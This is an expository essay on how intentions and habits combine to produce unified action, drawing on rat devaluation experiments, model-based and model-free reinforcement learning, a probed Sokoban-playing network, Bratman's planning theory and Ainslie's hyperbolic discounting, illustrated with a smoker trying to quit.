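An associationist can also appeal to links between acts and their outcomes. According to ideomotor theory, which Hermann Lotze and William James held in the nineteenth century and Bernhard Hommel has revived, the idea of an outcome calls up the act that produces it. A child who bangs a spoon hears the noise each time, and the movement and the noise become linked. The link also works in reverse, so when the child later thinks of the noise, the thought starts the movement. The idea of the outcome then helps produce the act, which it does not do when the link runs from a situation to the act.

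There is good evidence for such links in rats. Balleine describes experiments in which rats stopped pressing a lever because food no longer came, then started again after receiving a free pellet. A tone that predicts a certain food also makes rats favour the act that earns that food over an act that earns another. The click of a lighter may similarly make the smoker think of a cigarette, and so of reaching for one.

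Ideomotor links, through which the idea of an outcome prompts the act that produces it, work whether or not the agent wants the outcome. A free food pellet makes a rat resume pressing a lever even if it has come to dislike the pellets, and a tone that predicts a devalued food still makes the rat favour the act that earns that food. If these links alone controlled action, a waiter who dreaded dropping a tray would drop it. They explain how the idea of an outcome can select an act, but not how desire affects that selection.

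The unwanted pellet starts the pressing, but the rats then press less vigorously than rats that still like pellets. This suggests a second link, from the act to its outcome, through which the thought of pressing brings up the thought of a pellet and its current value to the rat. On its own, this link has the opposite defect, because it lets a rat assess an act it is already disposed to perform but doesn't explain why the act would come up in the first place. According to *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming*, recent versions of the best-known associative theory therefore include links in both directions.

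### A rat with two levers

That theory is the associative-cybernetic model, which Dickinson, Balleine and others developed. "Cybernetic" refers to feedback. Balleine's version has three memories and a motor system. The *habit memory* holds links from situations to acts, the *associative memory* holds links between acts and outcomes, and the *incentive memory* holds the value of each outcome, which the animal has learned by experience. The *motor system* adds up its inputs and produces the movement.

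Suppose a rat has learned to press a left lever for pellets and a right lever for sugar solution, and has since become sick after eating pellets. When it sees both levers again, the habit memory produces two equally strong urges, because nothing has happened at the levers to change either urge. The urge to press left activates the idea of that act in the associative memory, which activates the idea of pellets. The incentive memory supplies the value of pellets, now negative, which feeds back to the motor system and reduces the effect of the urge. The urge to press right goes through the same steps, but its effect increases. With invented numbers, and a movement that needs a total of 0.6, the result is as follows.

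| Lever | Urge from habit memory | Outcome called up | Feedback from its value | Total | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | Pellets | −0.4 | 0.1 | None |
| Right | 0.5 | Sugar solution | +0.4 | 0.9 | Press |

The rat passes the devaluation test on its first attempt, although its urges haven't changed. The model also explains incentive learning, because a rat that has never eaten a food while hungry has no entry for what the food is worth to a hungry rat. Every memory in the model consists of learned links, so a rat with a mind made of associations can meet both of Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, at least as far as we can tell from these tests.

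It doesn't follow that the operation claim is true of the rat. Suppose both urges activated their acts in the associative memory at once. Pellets and sugar would both come to mind, and feedback of −0.4 and +0.4 would reach the motor system with nothing to mark which value belonged to which lever. The values would cancel out, and the rat would have no reason to prefer the right lever. In the model, the rat therefore has to consider the levers one at a time or have a separate channel for each. Either way, the arrangement of the links matters as well as their strengths, as it did for the men pulling the cart. Separate learned links would not produce this rat's behaviour without something more to integrate them.

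Some people with schizophrenia seem to have the knowledge they need to choose between acts but not to integrate it. Balleine and his colleagues gave patients a devaluation test. The patients could describe what each act produced, and after devaluation they rated the outcomes just as healthy people did. Yet they had severe difficulty using the two pieces of knowledge together to choose the better act.

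### Links or propositions?

In 2009 the psychologists Chris Mitchell, Jan De Houwer and Peter Lovibond argued that people learn what goes with what by forming propositions, which are beliefs that can be true or false, and reasoning from them, not by forming links. A link from pressing to food merely makes one think of food when one thinks of pressing, whereas a proposition specifies whether pressing causes the food or only comes before it. Heyes and Dickinson's criteria seem to require that distinction, since an act is a sensible way to get food only if it causes food to come.

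Mitchell and his co-authors relied heavily on the effects of instructions. People who are told that a shock will follow a certain light begin to sweat when they see the light, before the two have ever occurred together. The devaluation experiments on people also show the effect of instructions. In the experiment with diamonds and gold bars, no participant had ever lost anything because of the gold, but one line of text was enough to make most of them largely stop working for it.

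The learned links that words have can't fully explain how readers respond when told that gold now reduces their money. An associationist can say that reading "gold" together with "reduce your money" makes gold seem unpleasant, and this may well happen. But a sentence with the same words reordered to say that money now reduces your gold would arouse the same ideas, and readers would respond to it quite differently.

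Some human learning doesn't follow belief. In 1985 Pierre Perruchet repeatedly sounded a tone and followed it with a puff of air to the eye about half the time. After several puffs in a row, people said they expected the next one less, much as gamblers expect red after a run of black, but they blinked more at the tone. Their blinking tracked the recent pairings, as the strength of a learned link would.

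For animals the dispute is more open, since nobody can give them instructions. *What can associative learning do for planning?* describes a simulation of two experiments in which orangutans, bonobos and ravens seemed to plan ahead. The simulated animals learned the value of each situation, including value it gained from what it led to, and chose their behaviour accordingly, without any reasoning. They reproduced the main patterns in the results. The article concludes only that associative learning remains a possible explanation. That caution seems right, because a model can fit behaviour after the fact without being how a raven produces it.

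So the propositional account is more convincing for what people do when they are told something, and the associative account is more convincing for blinks and perhaps for ravens. The smoker can clearly put her resolution into words, so it fits the propositional account better. She may have learned to refuse cigarettes by repetition, but she can also stop chewing gum as soon as her dentist tells her it is ruining a filling.

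### One act and one goal

When an agent passes a devaluation test, its action depends on what the action brings and how much the agent wants that outcome. This integrates two things learned separately, but it involves only one action and one goal. A rat's choice between two levers goes a little further, because the values of two foods affect a single decision. Even then, the rat can choose by following its stronger tendency, without noticing that two of its aims conflict.

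The philosopher Susan Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that animals can have reasons of this limited kind. She says they can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they act for reasons tied to a particular context without being able to carry those reasons over to everything else they do.

A person's intentions could be isolated from one another in this way too. The woman throws out her lighter so that she won't smoke, and she would keep it if she no longer cared about her health. She buys a train ticket so that she can sit on the porch with her brother, and she wouldn't buy one if he sold the cabin. Both acts would pass every test described here for serving a goal, but in August she would still have two intentions that she can't both carry out.

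## How several control systems produce one course of action

People who have to respond very fast make practised responses that they correct when they have more time, so more than one process seems able to control the same act. But when the smoker's colleague holds out the packet, she either takes a cigarette or doesn't. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several accounts of how processes that evaluate acts differently, and sometimes favour different acts, produce a single course of action.

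### Stored values and computed values

Reinforcement learning offers two ways to evaluate an act. In *model-free control*, the agent stores a value for each act in each situation, a single number for how well the act has turned out, and adjusts it after every attempt:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

This has the same form as Rescorla and Wagner's rule, with the stored value Q replacing the strength of a link and the reward r replacing the link's maximum strength. The difference r − Q is the *prediction error*. If smoking with coffee has a stored value of 0.5 and the speed of learning, α, is 0.2, a satisfying cigarette with a reward of 1 raises the stored value to 0.6.

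Many acts, such as reaching into a pocket, bring no reward of their own. In the standard equations, which *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* sets out, the prediction error for such an act also includes the stored value of the next one: r + Q(next) − Q(now). Reaching for the packet therefore gains value from lighting up, which gained its value from smoking. But the stored value contains no information about what the act leads to, so news about the outcome alone can't change it for the woman.

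In *model-based control*, the agent has learned which results its acts lead to and how often, and it computes each act's value when it has to choose. It multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. If the café owner announces a fine for smoking on the terrace, the computed value of smoking there drops at once, whereas the stored value drops only after the smoker has paid the fine a few times.

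Most researchers have treated model-based control as the source of goal-directed action and model-free control as the source of habits. They describe an agent that uses both with a weighted average:

Q = w·Q(model-based) + (1 − w)·Q(model-free)

At w = 1 the agent relies entirely on its model, and at w = 0 entirely on its stored values.

### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, devised a task in which the two kinds of control favour different choices. Seventeen people each completed 201 trials in a brain scanner. On each trial they first chose between two Tibetan characters. Character A led to, say, a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and character B did the reverse. Each screen offered two more options, which paid either a coin or nothing. The chances of a coin drifted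 slowly between 25% and 75%, so the participants had to keep learning.

Trials with a rare transition help distinguish choices based on stored values from choices based on a model of the task. Suppose a participant chooses A, unexpectedly reaches the blue screen and wins a coin. Because a reward followed A, the stored value of A rises. But someone with a model of the task would see that the blue screen is now worth visiting and that B is more likely to lead there.

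| What happened after choosing A | Stored values favour | A model favours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, coin | A again | A again |
| Rare screen, coin | A again | Switching to B |
| Usual screen, nothing | Switching to B | Switching to B |
| Rare screen, nothing | Switching to B | A again |

An example with invented numbers shows how w affects the choice. Both characters start with a stored value of 0.5, and the coin raises A's to 0.6 while B's stays at 0.5. The best option on the blue screen is now worth 0.7, and the best on the pink screen 0.4. The model then gives A a value of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49, and B a value of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61. With w at 0.39, the averages are 0.557 for A and 0.543 for B, so the participant will tend to stay with A. With w at 0.79, they are 0.513 and 0.587, so she will tend to switch, although she has learned the same things in both cases.

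Daw's participants relied partly on stored values and partly on a model of the task. They repeated a choice more often after it earned a coin, as stored values predict, but the coin's effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as a model predicts. The median w, the weight given to the model, was 0.39. Of the 17 participants, 14 showed a clear effect of reward, 10 showed the pattern expected from a model, and 7 showed both. Participants also tended to repeat their last choice whether or not it had earned a coin, which neither kind of control explains.

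In the brain scans, Daw and colleagues found signs of both model-based and model-free values in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain whose activity follows reward prediction errors. This was surprising because the standard view was that these errors came from a purely model-free system. The model-based signs were stronger in people whose choices relied more on a model. Daw and colleagues suggested that the two systems exchange information early on, for instance because model-based predictions help to train the stored values. A person could then save the results of her planning and act on them later without planning again. Other researchers have since disputed the analysis of the striatal signal, but the suggestion would fit the smoker, who reasons about each cigarette in her first week and later refuses without thinking.

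On the weighted-average account, the will is close to a pure sum of the two systems' outputs. The systems are united only because their outputs are on the same scale and so can be combined into one choice.

### A mixture or a muddle?

The evidence that people mix model-free and model-based learning may partly reflect participants' confusion about the task. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare describe how they built a two-step task to study habits and unexpectedly found effects of reward that neither kind of learning could explain. They suspected that participants had misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions as a story that gave a reason for the rare transitions. Nearly all signs of model-free learning then vanished.

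In a 2018 poster with almost the same title, Feher da Silva and Hare report that 21 people did a version of the task with magic carpets and 24 did one with spaceships. The median w was 0.76 for the carpets and 0.79 for the spaceships. It had been 0.27 among 206 people who did the task with conventional instructions.

Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated agents that used only a model, and gave some of them a false one. One type wrongly assumed that choosing a certain character first was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came next. Another learned faster after common transitions than after rare ones. Both types looked like mixtures of model-based and model-free control when their choices were analysed in the usual way, although neither had any model-free component. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), they add that many real participants misunderstand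 the task in important ways, and conclude that a simple choice between two kinds of learning can't account for people's behaviour in it.

That conclusion may go too far. Another team gave the magic-carpet story to a larger group of 59 people and again found a mixture, and excluding participants who had misunderstood something made no real difference. The effect of reward was also somewhat stronger in another group, for whom each option stayed in a fixed place on the screen, so that a sight could become linked to a hand movement. People probably do have some tendency to repeat rewarded actions, but the value of w estimated from a two-step experiment is a poor measure of it.

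### Two controllers and an arbiter

If an agent has two controllers, something has to determine how much each contributes. In theories of *arbitration*, the controllers compete and a further process resolves the competition, for example by favouring the system whose value estimates are less uncertain, or by weighing the expected gain from planning against the time and effort it takes. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn which strategy suits their environment, and concluded that the environment's demands do guide arbitration.

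Evidence from brain damage in rats also seems to support the idea that the controllers compete. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, review studies in which rats' actions stayed goal-directed even after extensive training if the dorsolateral part of the striatum was damaged. Damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial part, or to regions connected with it, made rats insensitive to what their actions produced and how much it was worth. Each controller seems to take over when the other fails.

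Balleine and Dezfouli doubt that an arbiter chooses between habit and planning, and nobody knows whether the brain contains one. A rat whose actions no longer depend on the value of its food may be acting out of habit, but it may also be confused or unable to combine what it knows. Habits are also fast, so a habitual movement might finish before slower planning has begun, without the two ever competing. If damage removes the habit, planning has more time to produce a movement.

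Another objection is that an arbiter only moves the problem back a step. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, raise this objection against theories in which habits run by default until a supervising system intervenes, because one can then ask what controls the supervisor. This is a serious problem if the supervisor has to understand the situation as well as the systems it supervises do. It is much less serious if the arbiter only compares two uncertainties and favours the system with the smaller one, since a thermostat can compare two temperatures without a second thermostat to control it. But such a simple arbiter unifies very little. It could settle which system moves the woman's hand on Wednesday without ever detecting that her August trip conflicts with her resolution.

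### Habits propose, goals approve

Balleine and Dezfouli propose that the control systems work together on every act. Their account builds on the associative-cybernetic model, in which the situation prompts an act and the value of the expected outcome then strengthens or blocks it.

In one of the experiments behind this account, experimenters trained rats to alternate strictly between two acts. The first act earned one food and the second earned another. The experimenters then withheld all food until the rats stopped performing both acts, and delivered a free portion of the first food. The rats responded with the second act, which had always followed that food in training, rather than the first act, which had produced it. They did so even when the experimenters had made the first food unattractive. The food was working as a cue for the next act, much as the end of a meal is a cue for the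 smoker.

The value of the food an act *earned* matters only later, when it affects how vigorously the rats perform it. So selecting an act and performing it depend on different things, and both contribute to the same movement.

Balleine and Dezfouli extend the account to whole routines. With practice, a rat's lever press and its walk to the food tray become one unit, or *chunk*. The habit memory contains the separate movements, while the system that evaluates outcomes treats the chunk as a single act with a single result. In the same way, a smoker can evaluate "having a cigarette" as a whole and, if she approves it, reach for her pocket, flick the lighter and take the first breath without evaluating each movement.

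On this account, unity comes from how the system is arranged. Every proposal has to pass the same kind of evaluation before it becomes a movement, so no separate arbiter has to choose between will and habit. This explains how one act becomes coherent, but two chunks that each pass the evaluation can still belong to plans that exclude each other.

### Habits as copies of past choices

The theories so far treat a habit as the product of past rewards. In *Habits without Values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) return to an older idea, that people form habits by repeating an action, whether or not it is rewarded. A cigarette that made the smoker cough would then strengthen her habit of smoking with coffee as much as one she enjoyed.

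Miller and colleagues' simulations reproduce the main findings on habits, including their persistence when the outcome loses its value or no longer depends on the act. They also explain why people in tasks like Daw's tend to repeat their last choice whether or not it was rewarded. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tested the idea more directly by varying how often people made a response independently of its value. More frequent choices during training produced stronger habits afterwards, and these habits had little relation to value-based measures of habit. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* likewise reports a tendency to repeat sequences of acts, and this tendency doesn't depend directly on past rewards.

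If this is right, model-free values and habits are different things, and an agent could have both. It would also change the explanation of what unifies behaviour, because a habit that copies past choices is only as orderly as those choices were. If the woman refuses cigarettes for six months because of her resolution, repetition will preserve the refusals, and she will seem resolute even on mornings when she isn't thinking about her resolution. But repetition preserved her smoking for twenty years in the same way. Nothing in the process checks whether one habit fits another, so whatever made the original choices has to ensure that they fit together.

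### Will and habit as phases of one act

In *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control*, Hommel (2019) rejects the assumption that all these accounts start from. He argues that will and habit are phases in planning a single act, and that almost every act involves both. An intention prepares certain links, which then run automatically.

The idea that will and habit are opposed goes back to the German psychologist Narziss Ach. His participants read nonsense syllables followed by rhymes, such as "zup" and then "tup", until rhyming became a habit. He then told them to reverse the letters instead, so that "zup" became "puz". They were slower and made more mistakes with the old syllables than with new ones, and Ach measured willpower by how well they overcame the habit. But when Kurt Lewin tried similar experiments, a single repetition sometimes interfered with a new intention, while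 300 repetitions could have no effect. Lewin concluded that a habit interferes only when it is part of the current plan. For example, someone used to door handles that move down has no trouble with one that moves up when their goal is to open the door, but may well push it the wrong way when they are on their way to fetch a glass of water.

Hommel's best evidence comes from an experiment in which people pressed a left or right key according to the colour of a circle. When they already knew the rule, a circle on the left began to activate the left hand, even if the correct key was the right one. Electrodes on the scalp detected this activation, but found none when the circle appeared before the rule. The automatic response to the circle's position therefore depended on participants having prepared for the task.

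Wood, Mazar and Neal (2022) take the opposite view. They reanalysed data that supposedly showed that habits depend on goals, and found that habits and goals have separate effects, which interact. The smoker's case seems to support their view, since she has no plan that includes smoking, yet the click of a lighter still moves her hand. Hommel could answer that people pursue several goals at once, and that she still wants the calm a cigarette used to bring. That may be true, but if any unwanted habit can be attributed to some leftover goal, his account becomes very hard to test.

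Hommel is more persuasive about how an intention can organise links. If preparing for a task turns on a whole group of links, then one state changes many dispositions together, which anyone who holds the operation claim has to deny. There is good evidence that this happens with the left and right keys, but the intention in such an experiment is only a few minutes old, so the results provide little evidence about a resolution that has to last until Friday.

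### What a model-free rule can build

So far "model-free" has described both a way of learning and a way of choosing, but a system can learn in a model-free way without choosing in one. Even if it learns only by strengthening whatever led to reward, it may develop something inside it that works like a model. An early example is *meta-reinforcement learning*, which Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2018. They trained a network with a model-free rule on many related tasks and then fixed the strengths of its connections. The network still learned in new tasks, because its activity carried information from one trial to the next. On a version of the two-step task, its choices showed the pattern expected from a system that uses a model.

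However, choices alone are weak evidence about mechanism. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) showed that a purely model-free agent can produce the same pattern after small changes to the task. Settling the question required looking inside a network.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned from 250 million moves, with no explicit model of the game and no planning procedure. Bush and colleagues counted it as planning only if it formed possible sequences of actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted under their influence.

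They began with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to extract a given piece of information from a network's internal activations. For each square, one probe was trained to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and another to predict the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that the network held for that square in one of its three layers. These probes predicted far better than probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed a good deal about its own future moves.

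Together, the predictions for the whole board formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network began with an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one or assigned a box to a different target. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the probes' predictions became more accurate during the wait. This ability to refine plans appeared early in training, at around the same point as the network started to solve extra levels when given more time.

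A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plan. They built 200 levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short route. They added the pattern of activation that meant "never" to the squares of the short route, and a pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long route. They did the same in 200 levels where a box, rather than the player, had two possible routes. For comparison, they added patterns from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. An attempt counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route.

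| Successful changes of plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, untrained probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Success with the untrained probes varied enormously from probe to probe, and the first-layer changes to the box's route are only moderately convincing. The researchers also had to keep adding the "never" pattern at every step, so they were partly holding the new plan in place. The evidence that the network *evaluates* its plans comes mostly from looking at examples. Even so, changing a few squares altered the player's route for a whole level, and the decoded plans changed too. A network with only separate links from each position to a move would not obviously behave this way.

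So a network can learn everything through trial and error, as in the origin claim, and still contain plans that guide its moves. Sokoban is a favourable case, because the game is laid out in squares and the network's layers have the same layout. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

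### What a general agent has to know

In 1991 Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that limits this idea. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply the term "world model" to anything from video generators to a policy for choosing actions. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate, for every state and action, of the probability of each possible next state.

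Their theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, always has at least two actions available, and sees the whole state. The probabilities never change, and they depend only on the current state and action. The agent always acts in the same way given the same history and goal. It can also pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals, and for each such goal its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Its behaviour then determines an estimate of every probability P with an error of at most

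√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a true probability of 0.7, an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle 50 sub-goals yields an estimate within about 0.10. If it can handle 500, the estimate is within about 0.03. The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent learned or how it works inside.

The proof derives the probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose pushing a door opens it 70% of the time. The agent is given a goal it can reach in either of two ways, by opening the door at most six times in ten pushes or by opening it more than six times, and it must signal with its first move which one it is attempting. A competent agent tries for more than six. If the dividing line is raised to seven, it tries for at most seven. This switch shows that the probability is close to 0.7, without anyone having to look inside the agent or watch the door.

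A second theorem shows that several steps matter because an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action can perform perfectly without its behaviour revealing anything about these probabilities. Richens and colleagues also tried the method on an agent in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error that shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of their world and to cases involving chance.

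The theorem proves that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but Richens and colleagues say it doesn't prove that the agent uses that information to plan. A table listing the right move for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem without any planning. Evidence about the mechanism still has to come from experiments like those on the Sokoban network.

In the theorem, the agent is also given its goals one at a time, and the only test is whether it can reach them. An agent could have an excellent model of the world and still hold goals that exclude each other.

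## How an intention lasts from one day to the next

An agent can wish for two incompatible things without error, but according to Michael Bratman's planning theory, intending both is a mistake. Bratman (1987) started from the fact that people have too little time and attention to work everything out at the moment of action. They therefore make partial plans, which settle some questions early and leave the details open. On Sunday, for example, the smoker decides not to smoke at Friday's party but leaves open what she will do with her hands.

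In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) describes how a partial plan shapes later thinking. The woman has already decided not to smoke on Friday, so she doesn't decide again each morning. She still has to find means, such as gum or a friend who doesn't smoke. The plan also filters out options that conflict with it, such as having just one cigarette to be sociable. Bratman (2016) connects these roles with the norms that an agent's plans should be consistent, include the necessary means, and be stable over time.

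The woman has been violating these norms ever since she combined her resolution with a plan to smoke on her brother's porch in August. But a norm doesn't make her notice the violation, and a filter can rule out only the options she compares with her plan.

Even a stable intention ought to be reconsidered in light of some news. Bratman thinks people seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider, and mostly rely on habits of reconsidering or not. An associationist can welcome this, because such habits are presumably learned. But the habits keep plans stable, and planning theorists say that a plan is a distinct kind of state.

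### Why not just beliefs and desires?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on agency, Donald Davidson at first held that to have an intention is to have a suitable desire and belief. Most philosophers of action now reject this view, largely because of Bratman's arguments.

Bratman imagined two equally attractive bookshops on his way home, with time to visit only one. Once he decides on one, he will plan his route around it, even though he finds it no more attractive than before. The decision has therefore added something to his desires. This addition is more than a belief about what he will do, because he can intend to stop at the bookshop without being at all sure he will, knowing that he tends to cycle home on autopilot. Similarly, a smoker who has failed to quit four times can intend to quit without being sure he will succeed.

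One reply is that deciding to do something makes us want it more. Robert Audi's account implies that if you decide to mow a neighbour's lawn, you come to want to mow it more than you want to do anything else. Joe Mintoff, in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, accepts that this would explain why intentions give us reasons to act, since desires are usually thought to do so. But he argues that such accounts conflict with long-standing principles, such as those about how our preferences relate to our judgments of what is preferable. Audi's account also has trouble with the smoker, who on Wednesday may want the cigarette more than anything else within reach and still intend to refuse it. Audi would have to say that her resolution disappears whenever the craving is strong enough and returns when it fades.

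Bratman later added self-governing policies, which are plans about the agent's own motives. The woman might adopt a policy of never counting a craving as a reason to smoke. Bratman argues that such policies can express the agent's own standpoint because they help to make her the same agent over time. This gives intentions a large role in unifying a person, but it doesn't explain what keeps a policy in place when she has a craving.

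### What keeps an intention going

In *The Will*, a summary of part of his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, Peter Carruthers proposes that intentions are "cold" states with no emotional force of their own, but that they acquire some when we recall them. If the woman values being strong-willed, remembering her resolution gives her a desire to keep it. She also feels good when she makes progress towards a goal and bad when something threatens it. If she notices that a cigarette would break her resolution, she feels bad, which discourages her from considering the cigarette further.

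Attention and movement also help an intention last. An active intention directs attention and memory to whatever is relevant to it, and the brain suppresses competing information. Choosing a movement likewise suppresses rival movements. In Carruthers's example, a student remembers that she has to study for a test. She looks for her textbook, thinks about where she left it, and prepares to fetch it. All of this makes her less likely to turn to her favourite video game instead.

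Carruthers denies that each intention has its own strength, the way each association does. He thinks a person's general capacity to act on intentions varies instead, growing as the prefrontal cortex matures and shrinking after a sleepless night. He adds that much apparent willpower is closer to emotional intelligence, since people who resist temptation often do it by changing the situation or looking away.

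If Carruthers is right, one state redirects attention, memory, feeling and movement together, and the operation claim does not allow for such a state. However, his account of suppression draws on research on attention and on preparing movements, processes that last seconds. The smoker's resolution is inactive for most of the week, while she sleeps or answers emails. Carruthers's mechanism can protect it only if something brings it to mind when the packet appears, and even then she may consider both options fully and want the cigarette more.

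### When the nearer reward looks larger

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks this change of preference is the main problem that a will has to solve, and that solving it requires no separate faculty. In Ainslie (2012), *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, he starts from a formula for how delay reduces the value of a reward:

V = A/(1 + kD)

V is the reward's present value, A is its amount, D is the delay, and k measures the person's impatience. As the delay grows, V falls steeply at first and then flattens, so psychologists call the pattern *hyperbolic discounting*. Suppose k is 1 per day, and a person can choose between 50 units of reward on a certain day and 100 units three days later.

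| When she compares them | Smaller, sooner reward | Larger, later reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days before the smaller reward | 50/(1 + 10) = 4.5 | 100/(1 + 13) = 7.1 |
| One day before the smaller reward | 50/(1 + 1) = 25 | 100/(1 + 4) = 20 |

Her preference reverses although she has learned nothing new about either reward. Standard economics avoids such reversals by assuming *exponential discounting*, in which a reward loses the same percentage of its value with each day of delay. At 30% a day, three more days' delay would reduce the 100 units to 34, so she would prefer the 50 however far away both rewards were. But people and animals often do reverse their preferences. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Breakdown of Will*, a review of an earlier book by Ainslie, gives the example of someone like the writer John Cheever, who would plan in the morning to stay sober and productive and then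 drink in the afternoon.

Now suppose she faces five such choices, ten days apart, and decides them all at once, one day before the first small reward. The five smaller rewards are worth 25 + 4.2 + 2.3 + 1.6 + 1.2 = 34.2, while the five larger ones are worth 20 + 6.7 + 4 + 2.9 + 2.2 = 35.7. She prefers the larger rewards again, even though her impatience hasn't changed, because the smaller reward has an advantage only when it is close, and four of the five are still far away. Ainslie calls this way of choosing *bundling*. Bundling would make no difference with exponential discounting, because she would prefer the same option in every pair.

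However, as Ainslie recognises, the woman could take the smaller reward today and resolve to wait on the other four occasions. That is worth 25 + 15.7, or 40.7, which is more than either of the consistent series. "I'll stop next week" is tempting because it would be the best option if she could count on herself to do it.

She can't, and Ainslie builds his account of willpower on this fact. If she smokes today, she has evidence that she will smoke next time too, which puts her hope of the whole series at risk. Ainslie compares her successive selves to countries that refrain from using nuclear weapons because a single use might lead to general war. Her later selves won't punish her for a lapse, but they will have less reason to hold out, because abstaining will seem pointless if others will give in anyway. Ainslie calls the result "a will without an organ, serving a self without a seat".

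He illustrates this with a smoker who is trying to quit. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now, she has no reason to refuse today's cigarette. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, one cigarette will do no harm, so she again has no reason to refuse it. Her refusal seems to matter only while her future smoking is undecided, which suggests that she values refusing as a precedent.

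The angel story is less conclusive than it looks, because Bratman could say that news as important as the angel's would lead anyone with a sensible plan to reconsider it. But Ainslie's direct objection to Bratman is good. Although people can keep a plan because they never reconsider it, they also reconsider a resolution in the middle of temptation, feel exactly what they are giving up, and keep it.

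Ainslie's account also explains why exceptions are dangerous. The woman could tell herself that August at the cabin doesn't count, and then perhaps that weddings don't either. A rule of never smoking makes any lapse obvious, whereas a dieter has to eat something and can always argue about how much. Ainslie suggests this is why most smokers eventually quit for good but only about 5% of overweight dieters keep the weight off, though the two groups surely differ in other ways.

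Ainslie's account only partly supports the view that the unity of an agent's intentions is built from learned associations. In *Intertemporal Bargaining in Habit* (2016), he says that people learn to treat present choices as test cases for later ones, which fits the claim that this unity is learned. He also does without a planner above the competing preferences. But a woman deciding whether to smoke today has to see today's cigarette as one of a series of choices that are all hers, and to infer from this one what she will do in the others. An association that only made her think of tomorrow whenever she thought of today wouldn't be enough for that inference.

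### Choosing once for a whole series

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested bundling in 2001 by offering students five choices between a smaller, sooner sum and a larger, later one. Ainslie reports that many more students waited for the larger sums when they had to make all five choices at once than when they expected to make each one separately. The same happened with slices of pizza. A third group could choose separately but first read that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. Their patience fell between the other two groups', although the suggestion's effect on choices about money was not statistically significant.

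Ainslie and John Monterosso found something similar in rats, which chose a larger, later amount of sugar water more often when one choice determined the next three trials. Adding up delayed rewards therefore doesn't require an agent to think about what kind of agent it is.

Larger totals might have made people more patient in these experiments, since people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, avoided this problem by keeping the totals at $500 and $1,000 and dividing them into instalments. They asked 252 adults to choose between imaginary payments, and adjusted the delay until both seemed equally good. With single payments, people would wait about 266 days for the $1,000. With three instalments the wait was 443 days per instalment, and with nine it was 715. The average increases were close to what the summed formula predicts,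 but individuals varied widely.

In *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2022), 302 smokers, who averaged about 19 cigarettes a day, made similar choices about imaginary gains or losses. Bundling increased the weight they gave to both delayed gains and delayed losses, but the increase was larger for losses. Nine instalments worked no better than three. Stein and colleagues suggest that treatment might therefore stress the lasting damage from smoking rather than the benefits of quitting, but the experiment involved no decisions about cigarettes.

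The experimenter created the series in all these bundled conditions. Ainslie's theory requires people to make the connection themselves, and the evidence that they do is much weaker. In *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018) criticise the earlier human studies, including one that Ainslie helped to run. They point out that Kirby and Guastello never offered the later choices they had promised, and that the suggestion they gave participants revealed the hypothesis under test.

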